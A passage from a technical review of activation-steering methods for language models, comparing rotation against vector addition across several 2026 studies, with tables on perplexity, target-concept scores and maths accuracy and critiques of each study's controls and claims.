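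As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a plane with two random axes. This had little or no effect on the target behaviour in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it caused erratic changes and often incoherent text. The control shows that the choice of plane matters, but its edits do not match the steering edits in size. In 4,096 dimensions, a random plane typically contains about 2 percent of an activation's length, so even a half turn moves the activation by only about 4 percent of its length. A stronger control would move the activation the same distance as the steering edit, but in a random direction.

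### Rotating in selected layers

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates activations by an offset, and only in some layers. It selects layers where the average activations of the two contrasting sets of texts have components of opposite sign along u. This criterion depends on where zero lies as well as on how well the sets separate. A layer with averages of 1 and −1 qualifies, while one with averages of 6 and 2 does not, even though its gap is twice as large.

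In eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method kept perplexity below Dang and Ngo's threshold at every angle, unlike Vu and Nguyen's versions. It also preserved general ability better. The table shows each method's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems at the angle where it steered most strongly.

| Model | No steering | Target angle, all layers | Adaptive, all layers | Offset, selected layers |
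|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |

Dang and Ngo attribute part of the improvement to norm preservation. They claim to prove that the target-angle formula changes an activation's length, but their proof shows only that a target of 0 degrees changes the vector. This is expected, because the target is the angle at which the activation ends up, not the amount it rotates by. Both formulas keep the in-plane length at r and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, so they preserve the total length exactly. A better explanation might be that an offset preserves the differences between activations, or that editing fewer layers does less damage.

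The study gives little evidence for comparing rotation with addition. It lists identical benchmark scores for addition and target-angle rotation in six of the eight models, and nearly all the scores for these two methods are zero in the two Gemma models. When a model no longer answers questions under a baseline method, its scores cannot show which method has the better trade-off.

### Rotation and addition at the same angle

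Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison of addition and rotation is the fairest so far. At one layer in each of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they brought every token's activation h to the same cosine with u, either by addition or by rotation in the plane of h and u. The resulting activations point in the same direction and differ only in length. If h starts at a right angle to u, addition lengthens it by 5 percent to reach a cosine of 0.3 and by 40 percent to reach 0.7, while rotation leaves its length unchanged.

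At weak settings, the two methods performed about equally well. At strong settings, addition had a similar average effect on the target but usually gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia text and better accuracy on a general knowledge test. To isolate the role of activation length, Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated the activations and multiplied them by a constant. The table shows the average change in the target score, in percentage points, and the perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value.

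| Cosine with u | Target score, length kept | Perplexity, length kept | Target score, length × 1.2 | Perplexity, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | 1.10 | +0.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | 1.71 | +6.0 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | 7.98 | +7.3 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | 151.8 | +4.8 | 83.5 |

Extra length nearly halves the perplexity at a cosine of 0.7, but the perplexity is still 83 times its normal value, which makes the model unusable. A cosine of 0.3 gives most of the benefit of steering, and length makes almost no difference there. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either method at moderate strengths, though they are evidence against strict norm preservation at high strengths.

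Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector can hold more information besides the steered concept. Normalisation makes this hard to accept as stated. Multiplying both the steered activations and everything that later layers write by 1.2 would leave every later normalised copy unchanged, including the one used to compute the final logits. Length can therefore matter only relative to what later layers write. A longer activation makes those writes relatively smaller, which would help if strong steering causes later layers to write the wrong things. If that is the explanation, multiplying only the later writes by 1.2 should make perplexity worse.

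In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva used one setting for all tokens and compared the methods at the same average cosine with u. Adding a fixed vector worked about equally well with and without restoring the original length. At strong settings, rotating every activation by the same angle led to much higher perplexity than adding a fixed vector and restoring the length. Both methods preserve length, so the difference must come from how much they rotate each token's activation. Addition rotates long activations less, and in Llama and Qwen the first token of a prompt has an exceptionally long activation. Addition's sensitivity to length, which is the motivation for using rotation instead, may therefore protect some tokens whose activations need to stay stable.

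The comparison covers one way of estimating u and only three kinds of concept. It also compares the methods at equal rotation angles, which may not change behaviour by the same amount on every dataset.

### Rotation with a gate

Other comparisons between rotation and addition change more than the geometry. Spherical Steering, which You, Deng and Chen introduced in 2026, rotates activations towards u in the plane of h and u. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method rotates an activation only if it matches −u sufficiently better than u. This gate can limit side effects by itself, and one could combine it with addition just as easily.

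*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) repeated its steering tests with gated rotation. Where the comparison was possible, the best directions for detecting a concept again differed from the best ones for steering. The tests matched the strength of the edits on neutral text, but the gate allowed larger edits on the test texts for some directions than for others. The paper did not test rotation without the gate, which would have separated the effect of direction from the effect of edit size.

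*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that spherical rotation protected models against harmful requests better than a matched additive update. If "matched" means that both edits use a step of the same length at right angles to the activation, the rotation still turns the activation further. A step that rotates it by 45 degrees turns it by only 38 degrees when added in a straight line. The advantage could then come from the larger turn and not from preserving the activation's length.

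Rotation did not do well in the broadest independent test either. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including Spherical Steering and difference-in-means addition. On a selection of concepts in Gemma-2-2B, addition raised the average rating for expressing the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered fluency by 0.26 and relevance to the instruction by 0.27. This comparison omits methods whose combined score improved by less than 0.1, and Spherical Steering is not in it. Its gate may make it better at correcting a behaviour than at introducing an arbitrary concept, and Gemma's activations vary unusually widely in length. The paper also measured side effects on safety, truthfulness and general ability, and found that no activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than a written prompt without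 causing more side effects.
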